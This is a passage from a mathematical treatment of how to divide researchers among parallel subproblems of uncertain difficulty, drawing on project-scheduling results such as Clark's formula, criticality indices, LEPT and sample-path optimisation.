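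All these figures rest on the strong assumption that work on every subproblem starts on the first day, including those nobody has thought of yet. Adding a sixth subproblem to a list of five adds only a third of a year if work on it starts with the others. If researchers discover it only after solving the first five, it adds the full 2 years, and the total rises to 6.57 years. Not knowing the length of the list therefore causes delay mostly through late starts, so completing the list early could save more time than the formula for a random $N$ suggests.

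It is also doubtful that $N$ and difficulty are independent. A poorly understood field might have both more subproblems and harder ones, which would make long lists take even longer to finish.

### Clark's formula for two normal variables

Exponential distributions tie the spread of a completion time to its average. With normal distributions, the two can be set separately, and so can the correlation between subproblems. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, worked out the case of two normal variables exactly. Let the completion times have means $m_1$ and $m_2$, standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and correlation $\rho$. Then

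$$E[\max(T_1,T_2)] = m_1\Phi(\alpha) + m_2\Phi(-\alpha) + a\,\varphi(\alpha),$$

$$a = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{a}.$$

Here $a$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two times, and $\alpha$ is the gap between their means in units of $a$ (unrelated to the Pareto constant). $\Phi(\alpha)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below $\alpha$, and it equals the criticality index of subproblem 1. $\varphi(\alpha)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $\alpha$.

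The first two terms average the means, weighted by how often each subproblem finishes last. The third is needed because a subproblem tends to finish last when it has taken longer than usual.

If two subproblems have mean completion times of 6 and 2 years, standard deviations of 3 and 1 years, and no correlation, then $a = 3.16$ and $\alpha = 1.26$. The subproblem with the longer mean finishes last 90% of the time, and the expected time to finish both is 6.16 years. The bias from using the longer mean alone is therefore 0.16 years, smaller than the half-year in the exponential case because these times vary less.

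For more than two variables, Clark treats the maximum of the first two as if it were normal, combines it with the third, and so on. This approximation can be very close. For three independent subproblems, each with a mean of 2 years and a standard deviation of 1, it gives an expected maximum of 2.848 years, and the exact answer is 2.846.

### Shared difficulty

Subproblems may be hard for the same reason. Two subproblems could both depend on a concept that nobody has yet, or the same shortage of computing power could slow work on both. Padmanabhan, Ahipasaoglu and colleagues (2021), in *Extremal Probability Bounds in Combinatorial Optimization*, cite evidence that task durations in ordinary projects depend on one another when tasks share resources or the same adverse event affects them all.

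In Clark's formula, a positive correlation makes $a$ smaller, which lowers the expected maximum:

| Correlation | Expected finishing time (years) |
|---|---|
| −1 | 6.33 |
| 0 | 6.16 |
| 0.5 | 6.08 |
| 1 | 6.02 |

With full correlation the answer should be exactly 6, since the larger subproblem then always takes longer. The remaining 0.02 arises only because the normal distribution allows completion times below zero.

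Ross cites a theorem by Vitale that extends this to any number of normal variables. If the means stay fixed and the difference between every pair varies less, the expected maximum can't rise. Increasing the correlations while holding each variable's spread fixed makes these differences vary less.

The effect is larger when the subproblems are alike. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the five exponential subproblems all depend on the same obstacle and take exactly the same time, and that otherwise they are independent. The expected finishing time is then the average of 2 and 4.57 years, or 3.28 years. If they always share the obstacle, it is 2 years, the same as for a single subproblem.

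Shared difficulty doesn't necessarily make a very long wait much less likely, though. If the two subproblems in the exponential example take $2X$ and $6X$ years, where $X$ is the same random factor with mean 1, the expected finishing time falls from 6.5 to 6 years, but the chance of taking more than 14 years falls only from 9.8% to 9.7%. The long waits come almost entirely from the larger subproblem, whose uncertainty hasn't changed.

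### Bounds that need only a mean and a spread

All of these calculations need a distribution, which researchers may have little basis for choosing. In 1954, two papers in the same journal issue showed how much one can say without it. Gumbel (1954), in *The Maxima of the Mean Largest Value and of the Range*, and Hartley and David (1954), in *Universal Bounds for Mean Range and Extreme Observation*, found the largest possible expected maximum of $n$ independent variables that share a distribution. If its mean is $\mu$ and its standard deviation is $\sigma$,

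$$E[M] \le \mu + \sigma\,\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{2n-1}}.$$

A short derivation uses the quantile function $x(u)$, the time within which a subproblem finishes with probability $u$. The mean is the integral of $x(u)$ from 0 to 1, and the expected maximum is the integral of $x(u)\,n u^{n-1}$, which gives more weight to long times. Their difference is

$$E[M] - \mu = \int_0^1 \big(x(u) - \mu\big)\big(n u^{n-1} - 1\big)\,du.$$

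The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this above by the product of the root mean squares of the two brackets. The first is $\sigma$. The second is $\sqrt{n^2/(2n-1) - 1}$, which simplifies to the fraction in the bound.

An exponential distribution with a mean of 2 years also has a standard deviation of 2 years. For five subproblems, the upper bound on the expected last completion time is therefore $2 + 2 \times 4/3 = 4.67$ years, while the exact value for the exponential is 4.57 years. Knowing that the distribution is exponential lowers the worst case by only about five weeks. The distribution that reaches the bound has the quantile function $x(u) = 0.5 + 7.5u^4$, so completion times range from six months to 8 years, and half of them are under a year.

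The bound is much looser for long lists. With 100 subproblems it gives 16.04 years, compared with 10.37 for the exponential. It also holds only if the standard deviation is finite, so it doesn't apply to the Pareto examples above, which is why five subproblems averaging 2 years each could take 7.2 years.

The worst case is longer if the subproblems may depend on one another. Papadatos (2014), in *Maximizing the expected range from dependent observations under mean-variance information*, reports a bound, found earlier by Bertsimas, Natarajan and Teo, on the expected last completion time. It is the best possible bound for given means and variances under any form of dependence. For $n$ subproblems with equal means and standard deviations, it simplifies to $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{n-1}$, or 6 years for the five in the example. The expected time reaches this bound if one of the five, equally likely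 to be any of them, takes 6 years and the others take 1 year each. Each subproblem then averages 2 years with a standard deviation of 2, and the project always takes 6 years.

Knowing each subproblem's full distribution narrows the range. Ross gives an upper bound that holds under any dependence. For any date $c$, the finishing time can't exceed $c$ plus the sum of the overruns past $c$. The bound on the expected finishing time is tightest when $c$ is the date at which the expected number of unsolved subproblems is one. For the two exponential subproblems, that date is 2.29 years and the bound is 7.02 years. The expected finishing time therefore lies between 6 and 7.02 years whatever the dependence between them, and is 6.5 years if they are independent.

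Newer work extends such worst-case bounds to networks in which some tasks must wait for others. Padmanabhan and colleagues calculate the highest possible probability of missing a deadline when planners know the distribution of each task's duration but not how the durations depend on one another. If no subproblem has to wait for another, this is the sum of each subproblem's probability of missing the deadline, capped at 1. Xu and Burer (2017), in *A Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Bound on the Expected Optimal Value*, start from a sample of past outcomes and consider every distribution close enough to it. In their experiments, the bound tightened as the sample grew, while a bound based on means, variances and correlations stayed the same. Their method requires independent observations of the uncertain quantities, which are hard to get for a subproblem that researchers will solve only once.

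## Choosing a fixed split before the difficulties are known

When every subproblem has its own team, uncertainty about difficulty lengthens the project, but there is no split to choose. When the subproblems share one pool of researchers, uncertainty also changes the best way to divide the pool. The power rule's shares for the running example, 10% and 90%, assume that the difficulties are known. A planner who doesn't know them can at best choose the split with the earliest average finishing time.

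### What a little extra effort saves

If a subproblem is the last to finish, shortening it by one day makes the project finish a day sooner. Otherwise, the project's finish date doesn't change. The average saving is therefore one day times the probability that the subproblem finishes last, which is called its criticality index.

Extra researchers don't usually remove a fixed number of days, though. In the effort model they speed up all the work on a subproblem, which saves more time when there turns out to be a lot of work. Cutting a completion time $T_i$ by 1% saves 1% of $T_i$ if subproblem $i$ finishes last, and nothing if it doesn't. The average saving is 1% of

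$$E[T_i;\ i \text{ last}],$$

which is the average of $T_i$ with every case where another subproblem finishes later counted as zero. Since the last completion time is the finishing time, we can also write it as $E[M;\ i \text{ last}]$.

*Sensitivity Analysis and Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Stochastic Activity Networks* (Wan, Fu and Marcus, 2021) gives both results for general project networks. The criticality index applies when a change shifts every possible duration by the same amount, and the second quantity applies when it multiplies them all by the same factor.

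The two can differ a lot. With the two full-speed teams that need 2 and 6 years on average, and exponential times, the smaller subproblem finishes last 25% of the time. Taking a tenth of a year off it in every case therefore reduces the average last completion time by 0.025 years. Working 5% faster on it also lowers its own average by a tenth of a year, but reduces the average last completion time by 0.044 years, because the biggest cuts come when it runs long, which is when it tends to finish last.

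### The share-of-finishing-time rule

These savings lead to a rule for the best fixed split. The rule is our own derivation, although its ingredients are standard.

Raising a subproblem's effort by 1% cuts its completion time by about $p$ per cent. Per unit of effort added, the expected finishing time therefore falls at the rate

$$\frac{p}{e_i}\,E[M;\ i \text{ last}].$$

At the best split this rate has to be the same for every subproblem, since otherwise moving a few people from a low rate to a high one would help. If all the subproblems have the same $p$, the shares must be proportional to $E[M;\ i \text{ last}]$. These quantities add up to $E[M]$, because some subproblem always finishes last. So

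$$e_i = \frac{E[M;\ i \text{ last}]}{E[M]}.$$

Each subproblem gets a share of the effort equal to its share of the expected finishing time. That share of the time depends on the split, so finding the split means solving an equation.

Any split that satisfies the equation is optimal. Each completion time is a convex function of effort, meaning that each added unit of effort saves less time than the one before. The maximum of convex functions is convex, and so is its average, so no other split does better.

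The derivation assumes that the average finishing time is finite and that effort changes the speed of the work but not the amount. It doesn't assume that the subproblems are independent. If the subproblems have different values of $p$, the shares are proportional to $p_i\,E[M;\ i \text{ last}]$ instead. If a subproblem has a serial floor, only the cases in which it finishes last and takes longer than its floor count toward its share.

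Ties need separate treatment. *Unbiased Estimates for Gradients of Stochastic Network Performance Measures* (Krivulin, 1993) shows that we can average the savings case by case, as we did above, if the two quantities being compared are independent and at least one of them varies continuously. It also gives an example in which both quantities depend on the same random number and tie in every case at one setting, where the average has a kink and no single slope. Known difficulties produce a similar kink at the 10% to 90% split. Both subproblems tie for last there, so the shares of the finishing time are undefined and the power rule applies instead.

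In 1994, Bowman studied a related problem, which Wan and colleagues restate. A manager with a fixed budget can pay to reduce the average length of each task, at a price per unit that differs between tasks. Under the best plan, an extra dollar would reduce the expected finishing time by the same amount on any task that the manager has shortened but could shorten further. The rule above applies the same condition to a pool of people with diminishing returns.

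### The running example with uncertain difficulties

Suppose the work contents of 2 and 6 person-years are now averages of independent exponential distributions. With a share $e$ on the smaller subproblem and square-root returns, the average completion times are $m_1 = 2/\sqrt{e}$ and $m_2 = 6/\sqrt{1-e}$, and the expected finishing time is

$$E[M] = m_1 + m_2 - \frac{m_1 m_2}{m_1 + m_2}.$$

The smaller subproblem's part of it is

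$$E[M;\ 1 \text{ last}] = m_1\left(1 - \Big(\frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}\Big)^2\right).$$

The rule holds when the smaller subproblem has about 27% of the pool, which gives an expected finishing time of 8.39 years. An even split gives 9.19 years, so moderately favouring the larger subproblem helps. But giving the smaller subproblem only 10%, the share calculated from averages, leads to an expected finishing time of 9.49 years, which is longer than under an even split.

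At the best split, the smaller subproblem finishes last 35% of the time but gets 27% of the effort. Its share of the effort is smaller because the project takes 6.3 years on average when the smaller subproblem finishes last, compared with 9.5 years when the larger one does.

The exact share matters little near the optimum. Putting anywhere from 20% to 35% of people on the smaller subproblem delays completion by at most six weeks compared with the best split, while putting only 5% on it delays completion by three years. As with known difficulties, assigning too few people to the smaller subproblem causes a longer delay than assigning too many.

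The split based on averages does worst when returns diminish quickly:

| $p$ | Smaller subproblem's best share, difficulties known | Best share, exponential difficulties | Expected finishing time at that share (years) | Expected finishing time with the share from averages (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 33% | 11.40 | 12.00 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 27% | 8.39 | 9.49 |
| 0.25 | 1.2% | 21% | 7.30 | 9.03 |
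| 0.1 | 0.002% | 17% | 6.78 | 9.00 |

At $p = 0.1$, the power rule assigns a tiny group to the smaller subproblem, and that group finishes last half the time. Moving a few more people to it would have sped it up considerably and barely slowed work on the larger subproblem.

In this example, the extra effort goes to the smaller subproblem, whichever of the two is more uncertain. The best share for the smaller one is 24% if only the larger is uncertain (exponential, with the smaller taking exactly 2 person-years) and 25% if only the smaller is uncertain. At the 10% to 90% split, the smaller subproblem accounts for roughly half of the expected finishing time in both cases. Adding 1% of the pool to it raises its effort by a tenth, whereas the same people would raise the larger one's effort by only about a ninetieth.

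In an extreme case, only one of the two subproblems needs any work, and nobody knows in advance which. One completion time is always zero, so the finishing time is the sum of the two, and the best shares are proportional to average work content raised to the power $1/(1+p)$. With $p = 0.5$, the exponent is 2/3, compared with 2 when the difficulties are known, and the smaller subproblem gets 32% of the effort.

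A research manager who believes that the whole field is harder than it looks, by some unknown factor, has no reason to change the split. If the work contents are $2X$ and $6X$ person-years, where $X$ is the same random factor for both, the 10% to 90% split makes the subproblems finish together whatever $X$ turns out to be. It is therefore still the best split, and the expected finishing time is 6.32 years if $X$ averages 1. Only uncertainty that the subproblems don't share is a reason to move people to the smaller one.

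### Where the criticality index misleads

A task's criticality index is the percentage of simulation runs in which it is on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks. Project planners have used the index since the early 1960s. McShane (2026), in *Algorithm for identifying and Prioritizing non critical path delays*, credits it to early simulation studies that drew random task durations many times, and says it exposed tasks that looked safe in the ordinary schedule but could still delay the project. *Prioritizing Risks*, from the US Government Accountability Office, uses the same calculation and calls the result risk criticality.

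In a network, several chains may run through the same task, so the task's criticality index is the sum of those chains' indices. Listing every chain is slow for a large project. Dodin and Elmaghraby's *Approximating the Criticality Indices of the Activities in PERT Networks* presents a way to approximate the index without listing them all, and its results came very close to those of extensive simulation.

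The index can nevertheless be a poor guide to where effort should go. Suppose subproblem A always takes 5 years, while B takes 1 year with probability 0.8 and 21 years with probability 0.2. Both average 5 years, and the expected time to finish both is 8.2 years. A finishes last four times as often as B, but cutting B's duration by 10% saves slightly more time on average than cutting A's by 10%. The cut to B saves 2.1 years in 20% of cases, or 0.42 years on average, while the cut to A saves half a year in 80% of cases, or 0.40 years on average.

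Now suppose A and B share one pool with square-root returns, and those durations are the times each would take with the whole pool. Dividing effort in proportion to the criticality index gives B 20%, and the expected finishing time is 13.86 years. The share-of-finishing-time rule gives B 51% and reduces the expected time to 11.60 years. In the running example, using the criticality index would put 32% of the pool on the smaller subproblem and delay the project by only about three weeks. The delay is much longer when a subproblem is rarely last but takes very long when it is.

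Several people have criticised the index on related grounds. In *Criticality in Stochastic Networks*, Williams (1992) called the usual definition "insufficiently general, and often counter-intuitive" and paired it with another measure, cruciality. Peternella (2016) reviews this debate in a bachelor's thesis, *Criticality of Tasks within Project Management*, and defines cruciality as the correlation between a task's duration and the duration of the whole project. On this account, criticality is for managing a task's duration and cruciality for managing its uncertainty. Williams (1993) argued in a later article on management decisions that planners must use both.

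A and B show why one measure wouldn't be enough. A's duration never varies, so it can't explain any variation in the project's duration, and its cruciality is effectively zero. B's cruciality is 1, the highest possible value, because the project takes 21 years whenever B does and 5 years otherwise. Criticality strongly favors A and cruciality entirely favors B, even though a 10% cut to either would save nearly the same amount of time on average.

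Peternella also reports two objections by Elmaghraby. The first is that the index ranks a short task and a long task that follows it equally, because both are certain to be on the critical path, although the project's length depends more on the long one. If the tasks take 1 and 9 years, the equal ranking is right for a fixed cut, since a month off either task saves a month, but wrong for a proportional one, since a 10% cut saves 0.1 years on the short task and 0.9 on the long one. $E[T_i;\ i \text{ critical}]$, the network version of the quantity in our rule, distinguishes the two tasks. The second objection is that cruciality, as a correlation, captures only a linear relationship between a task's duration and the project's, and the true relationship need not be linear. Elmaghraby's review, *On criticality and sensitivity in activity networks* (2000), covers how the average and variance of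 a project's length respond to the average and variance of each task.

*On the sensitivity of project variability to activity mean duration* (1999) summarises Cho and Yum's measure as the effect of a task's variability on the variability of the whole project. Acebes and Pajares (2021) offer a newer index of how much each task contributes to the project's uncertainty, with values that add up to 100%. The shares in our rule also add up to 100% for parallel subproblems, but they divide the project's expected length, which is what matters to someone who wants to finish sooner. The uncertainty measures are more useful for someone who has promised a date and wants to know what could make them miss it.

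### A higher average and a wider spread

A subproblem can delay the project because it takes long on average or because its duration varies widely. Clark's formula for two normal completion times separates the two effects. Differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial E[M]}{\partial m_1} = \Phi(\alpha), \qquad \frac{\partial E[M]}{\partial \sigma_1} = \frac{\sigma_1 - \rho\,\sigma_2}{a}\,\varphi(\alpha).$$

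The derivative with respect to the average is the criticality index again, since raising the average shifts all the possible durations equally. The derivative with respect to the standard deviation is how much an extra year of standard deviation adds when the average stays fixed.

In the earlier example, the two subproblems have averages of 6 and 2 years, standard deviations of 3 and 1 years, and no correlation. Adding a year to the larger subproblem's average adds 0.90 years to the expected finishing time, and adding a year to its standard deviation adds 0.17. For the smaller subproblem, the figures are 0.10 and 0.06. Spread matters more, relative to the average, for the smaller subproblem because it seldom finishes last and a wide spread makes that possible.

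Speeding up a subproblem by 1% lowers both its average and its standard deviation by 1%. The total saving is 1% of

$$m_1\,\Phi(\alpha) + \sigma_1\,\frac{\sigma_1 - \rho\,\sigma_2}{a}\,\varphi(\alpha),$$

which is $E[T_1;\ 1 \text{ last}]$ for normal variables. The spread accounts for 9% of the saving on the larger subproblem and 22% on the smaller. The criticality index leaves this part out.

When difficulties are correlated, a wider spread can lower the expected finishing time. If the correlation in this example is 0.5, widening the smaller subproblem's standard deviation lowers the expected finishing time at a rate of 0.02 years per extra year of standard deviation. The smaller subproblem then follows the larger one's ups and downs more closely, so it finishes last less often. The effect is tiny here, but planners can't assume that every reduction in uncertainty helps.

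Suppose the work contents in the running example are independent and normal. Under the same formula, the best share for the smaller subproblem is 16% if each standard deviation is a fifth of the average, and 21% if it is half of the average, compared with 10% under the power rule. Probably few researchers can predict a subproblem's work content to within about 20%, so the 10% figure looks too low for most real cases.

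### When the change is large

All of these savings are for small changes. Cho and Yum objected that planners often make large changes, and that the slope at the starting point predicts their effects badly.

A small network in Wan and Fu's *Sensitivity Analysis of Arc Criticalities in Stochastic Activity Networks* (2020) illustrates the problem. It has five tasks in three chains: 1, 3 and 5; 2 and 5; and 1 and 4. The tasks' durations are normally distributed, with averages of 10, 10, 15, 12 and 9 and standard deviations of 2. Wan and Fu then vary the average for task 2. When it is 35, the task has a criticality index of 0.9975, so shortening it looks like an excellent use of money.

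They point out that a manager can't decide how much to shorten a task from the index alone, because a much shorter task may no longer be on the critical path. They then look for the shortest average duration that keeps the index at 0.7 or above. Using simulated slopes and Newton's method (a standard procedure for solving equations), they reach 26.8 in four steps.

We can estimate the effect of those reductions with Clark's formula if we ignore the chain of tasks 1 and 4, which is almost never the longest. Shortening task 2 from 35 to 26.8 lowers the expected finishing time from 44.0 to 36.5, so a reduction of 8.2 saves 7.5. A second reduction of 8.2 saves only 2.4. The threshold of 0.7 is arbitrary, though. A manager should stop shortening a task when another task offers a larger saving for the same cost, and that may happen at an index above or below 0.7.

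Wan and colleagues illustrate Cho and Yum's objection with the same network by reducing task 2's average duration from 25 to 20. With the 2020 paper's other durations, the task's criticality index is 0.5 when its average is 25, which predicts a saving of 2.5. The actual saving is 1.27, because the index falls to 0.07 as the task gets shorter.

Cho and Yum's remedy was to estimate the criticality index at several averages, fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, and calculate the area under the curve. Wan and colleagues compared this with their own method, which extrapolates from the slope and its rate of change, by cutting one task's average by 10% in random networks of 60 to 300 tasks. The two methods agreed closely for normal durations. For exponential durations, Cho and Yum's method gave savings 6% to 47% lower, and direct simulation supported the higher figures. The likely reason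 is that the area under the criticality curve gives the right saving when a cut shifts all the durations by the same amount, but lowering an exponential average shrinks the long durations most. If effort speeds research up in proportion, anyone who uses the criticality index to value that effort will make the same error.

### Finding the split by simulation

With more than a few subproblems, or with distributions that have no convenient formula, a computer can find the best fixed split by simulation. The share-of-finishing-time rule suggests a simple procedure:

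1. Choose a starting split, such as the one from the power rule.
2. Draw a work content for every subproblem from its distribution. If some difficulties are shared, draw them together.
3. Calculate each completion time under the current split and find the last one.
4. Add that time to a running total for the subproblem that finished last.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, then divide each subproblem's total by the grand total. These are the shares of the finishing time.
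6. Move each subproblem's effort part of the way towards its share of the finishing time, and start again from step 3 with the same draws. Stop when the two agree.

Moving only part of the way prevents the procedure from overshooting. In the exponential example, if the smaller subproblem's share starts at 10% and moves all the way to the calculated value each time, it goes to 50%, 13%, 43% and 17%. With half-steps it goes to 30%, 27.2% and 26.9%, and the last of these is almost exactly right. If the difficulties are nearly certain, even half-steps may be too large, because a small change in the split can then change which subproblem finishes last in nearly every draw.

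Reusing the draws matters because the finishing time varies widely. Its standard deviation at the best split is almost 7 years, so an average over 10,000 draws is uncertain by about 0.07 years. That is more than half the difference in average finishing time between giving the smaller subproblem 20% and giving it 27%.

One could instead estimate the slope by simulating two nearby splits and subtracting. Krivulin compares the methods by how fast their mean squared error falls as the number of runs grows. Cutting the mean squared error to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many runs if the two splits use separate draws, a hundred times as many if they share draws, and only ten times as many if the planner averages the exact slope from each run. This last method is called infinitesimal perturbation analysis, and step 4 is a simple version of it. One set of runs gives the slopes for all the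 subproblems.

Wan and Fu reduce the noise further. They draw the durations of all the tasks except one and calculate the threshold above which that task would be critical. For parallel subproblems, the threshold is simply the latest of the other completion times. They can then calculate the probability of exceeding it exactly instead of recording a yes or a no. They prove that the resulting estimate of the criticality index never has a larger variance than simple counting. For an exponential duration with average $\mu$ and threshold $m$, the corresponding estimate of how fast the expected finishing time rises with $\mu$ is

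$$\Big(1 + \frac{m}{\mu}\Big)e^{-m/\mu}.$$

Wan and colleagues print $(1+m)/\mu$ in place of the first bracket, which must be a mistake, because the result would then depend on whether time is measured in months or years. Because the threshold doesn't depend on the task's own average, the same set of draws can be used for every value of that average. Computing a whole criticality curve this way took roughly a hundredth of the time of an earlier method by Bowman.

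Wan and colleagues also tested how much time a good allocation saves. They gave each task in their random networks a random price per unit of reduction and set a budget that would pay for a fifth of all possible reductions. Both their algorithm and Bowman's shortened the expected project length by roughly 40% to 50%. Some of this is probably due to the test's design, because a network with dozens of tasks has many that rarely affect the finish date and that a manager can leave alone. A short list of parallel subproblems has fewer of these.

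An alternative is to draw one large sample, keep it fixed, and use an ordinary optimisation program to optimise the average over that sample. *Sample-Path Optimization in Simulation* (Gurkan, Ozge and Robinson, 1994) describes this method and reports trials on project networks with up to 110 random tasks. Such problems still serve as tests for new methods. SimOpt, a library of test problems for simulation software, includes a 13-task project network with a convex objective and lists its best solution as unknown.

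*Resource Allocation in Activity Networks under Stochastic Conditions* (Elmaghraby and Morgan, 2007) comes closest to the model used here. Each task requires an exponentially distributed amount of work. The planner can choose any function to relate a task's duration to that amount and to the resources the task receives. The paper combines sample-path optimisation with geometric programming, a technique for problems built from sums of positive power terms.

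The fixed-split problem has exactly this form under the power speed-up function. Let $x_{ik}$ be the work content of subproblem $i$ in draw $k$, and $M_k$ the finishing time in that draw. With $N$ draws, the task is to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k M_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{x_{ik}}{e_i^{\,p}\,M_k} \le 1 \ \text{ and } \ \sum_i e_i \le 1.$$

Replacing every variable by its logarithm makes the problem convex, so standard software can solve it even if each subproblem has its own $p$.

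A 2007 master's thesis, *A Sample-path Optimization Approach for Optimal Resource Allocation in Stochastic Projects*, extends the approach to projects with more than 100 tasks. It minimises expected cost rather than finishing time, so someone has to put a price on delay. Elmaghraby and Ramachandra (2014), in *Optimal resource allocation in activity networks*, also minimise cost, which they define as the sum of resource costs and penalties for lateness. They argue that stochastic programming, the usual method for decisions under uncertainty, is inadequate when planners know the work content only as a probability distribution. When work content is exponentially distributed, they model the project as a Markov chain, a process that moves randomly between states, with the probability of each move depending only on the current state.

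## Moving effort as subproblems are solved or resist solution

With exponentially distributed difficulties, solving both subproblems in the running example takes 8.39 years on average under the best fixed split. Reallocation shortens this because the group that finishes first can help the other. Researchers may also want to move people when a subproblem remains unsolved for longer than expected, because the delay can change their estimate of how hard it is.

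### More subproblems than teams

Suppose again that each subproblem can use only one team at a time, and that there are more subproblems than teams. The teams are equally fast, so the only decision is which subproblems to leave waiting. If the amount of work each subproblem needs is exponentially distributed, with different averages for different subproblems, the expected time to solve all of them is lowest when the teams always work on the unsolved subproblems with the longest expected times. Scheduling theorists call this rule LEPT, for "longest expected processing time".

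Bruno and Downey proved this for computing jobs on two parallel machines in 1977, according to Weber's *Scheduling Stochastic Jobs on Parallel Machines to Minimize Makespan or Flowtime*. Bruno, Downey and Frederickson extended the proof to any number of machines in *Sequencing Tasks with Exponential Service Times to Minimize the Expected Flow Time* (1981), and Van der Heyden did so independently the same year.

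Take three subproblems that need 4, 1 and 1 years on average, and two teams. Under LEPT one team starts on the long subproblem and the other on a short one. The first success comes after 0.8 years on average. There is an 80% chance that it is the short subproblem, which leaves the long one and the other short one, and these take another 4.2 years. Otherwise two short ones remain, and they take 1.5 years. The expected finishing time is

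$$0.8 + 0.8 \times 4.2 + 0.2 \times 1.5 = 4.46 \text{ years}.$$

If both teams start on the short subproblems, the first success comes sooner, after half a year, but the long subproblem and a short one always remain. The total is then $0.5 + 4.2 = 4.70$ years, about three months longer.

The difference comes from idle time. The three subproblems take 6 team-years of work on average, whatever their order. Both teams are busy until only one subproblem remains, and then one team works alone. The expected finishing time is therefore 6 years minus the expected time both teams are busy. That busy time is 1.54 years under LEPT and 1.30 years if the short subproblems go first. Weber proves more generally that LEPT keeps every team busy for as long as possible. He notes that the same result solves a puzzle Cox posed in 1959 about how to make a supply of nylon stockings last when the wearer always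 needs two.

His proof of the theorem compares the value of a little extra work on each subproblem, which is the hazard rate times the delay that solving it would remove. In the example, a short subproblem is four times as likely as the long one to be solved in the next month. But solving it at the outset would bring the finish forward by only 0.26 years, compared with 2.96 years for the long one. A month of extra work is therefore worth $0.25 \times 2.96 = 0.74$ months on the long subproblem and 0.26 months on a short one.

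### Letting people join the remaining subproblem

The running example has no cap on team size. The whole pool can work on the last unsolved subproblem, although with square-root returns. Dynamic programming finds the best policy by starting from the end. If only the smaller subproblem remains, the pool needs 2 years on average, and if only the larger remains, it needs 6. Before the first success, let $e$ be the smaller subproblem's share of effort. The expected finishing time is then

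$$V = \min_e \frac{1 + \frac{\sqrt{e}}{2}\times 6 + \frac{\sqrt{1-e}}{6}\times 2}{\frac{\sqrt{e}}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{1-e}}{6}}.$$

The denominator is the rate at which first successes arrive. The numerator adds the work left after the first success to the waiting time. We calculate that the expected finishing time is lowest at a share of 29%, where it is 7.07 years, 1.3 years sooner than under the best fixed split. Since the hazard rates are constant, researchers learn nothing from failure and have no reason to move until one subproblem is solved.

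Weber's way of valuing work explains the 29%. Solving the smaller subproblem first would cut the expected remaining time from 7.07 years to 6. Its hazard is 1/2 per person-year, so a person-year of progress on it is worth 0.53 years. Solving the larger one first would cut the expected remaining time to 2 years. Its hazard is 1/6, so a person-year of progress on it is worth 0.84 years. With square-root returns, the best shares are proportional to the squares of these values, which gives 29% to the smaller subproblem and 71% to the larger.

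| Smaller subproblem's initial share | Fixed split (years) | With reallocation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | 8.00 |
| 5% | 11.45 | 7.28 |
| 10% | 9.49 | 7.16 |
| 29% | 8.39 | 7.07 |
| 50% | 9.19 | 7.12 |
| 75% | 12.37 | 7.29 |

When people can move between subproblems, the initial split matters little. Starting with anywhere from 10% to 50% of the pool on the smaller subproblem adds at most five weeks compared with the optimum. A research manager in this position should probably worry less about the initial split than about whether people will be able and willing to change subjects later.

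When the difficulties were known, reallocation saved nothing as long as the initial shares were right, so the whole saving here comes from not knowing which group will finish early. The size of the saving depends on the returns to effort. With linear returns, where the order of work doesn't matter, reallocation brings the finish forward from 11.40 years to 8. At $p = 0.1$ it saves only ten weeks, because the newcomers add little speed.

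Moving effort saves more time when there are more subproblems. If five subproblems average 2 person-years each, a fixed even split takes 10.2 years on average under square-root returns, while sharing the pool evenly among the unsolved subproblems takes 6.5. For ten such subproblems, the averages are 18.5 and 10.0 years.

Researchers can rarely switch topics instantly. Suppose that after one subproblem is solved, the researchers who move to the other spend a year learning it and contribute nothing during that time. The expected finishing time in the running example rises from 7.07 to 7.31 years, which is still more than a year shorter than with a fixed split.

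The calculation extends to any list of subproblems, with one value for each set still unsolved. If a third subproblem that also averages 2 person-years is added, the best initial split is 58% on the largest and 21% on each of the others. If one of the smaller ones is solved first, the largest then gets 71% and the other 29%. If the largest is solved first, the remaining two get half each. The expected finishing time is 7.99 years. Ten subproblems have 1,023 possible unsolved sets, which a computer can handle easily. The best split depends only on which subproblems are unsolved because the hazards are constant; otherwise it also depends on how much work each subproblem has already received.

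### Learning difficulty from failure

It seems more realistic that researchers don't know the success rate and revise their estimate as they work. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), an economic model of research, describes difficulty in this way, as an unknown rate at which a valid approach yields a solution. (Failure can also be a sign that the approach is bad, which is a reason to try another approach to the same subproblem.)

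A convenient way to represent the uncertainty is a gamma distribution over the success rate $\lambda$, with shape $a$ and rate $b$. It corresponds roughly to having seen $a$ successes in $b$ person-years of similar work. For a given $\lambda$, the chance that the subproblem survives $t$ person-years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging over the gamma distribution gives

$$P(\text{unsolved after } t) = \Big(\frac{b}{b+t}\Big)^{a}.$$

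The hazard is the rate at which the logarithm of this probability falls:

$$h(t) = -\frac{d}{dt}\,a\ln\frac{b}{b+t} = \frac{a}{b+t}.$$

So the hazard falls with every person-year of failure, although the true success rate never changes, and the expected remaining work, $(b+t)/(a-1)$ for $a > 1$, grows. With $a = 2$ and $b = 6$, a new subproblem has a hazard of 0.33 per person-year and an expected remaining work of 6 person-years. After 6 person-years without success, the hazard is 0.17 and the expected remaining work is 12 person-years.

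When every job must be finished, a job's falling chance of success can be a reason to keep working on it. *Scheduling jobs with stochastic processing requirements on parallel machines to minimize makespan* (Weber, 1982) proves that always processing the unfinished jobs with the lowest hazard rates, meaning those least likely to finish with a little more work, minimises the expected time at which the last job finishes. The result assumes identical machines working in parallel. Each job occupies at most one machine at a time and can be interrupted and resumed. The jobs' total processing times are independent and come from the same distribution, whose hazard rate either never rises or never falls as work accumulates. The jobs may differ only in how much processing they have already received.

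If failure lowers the hazard, the subproblem with the lowest hazard is the one that has received the most work. Under the rule, teams therefore stay with that subproblem. Further failure only lowers its hazard, so no team ever leaves a subproblem before solving it.

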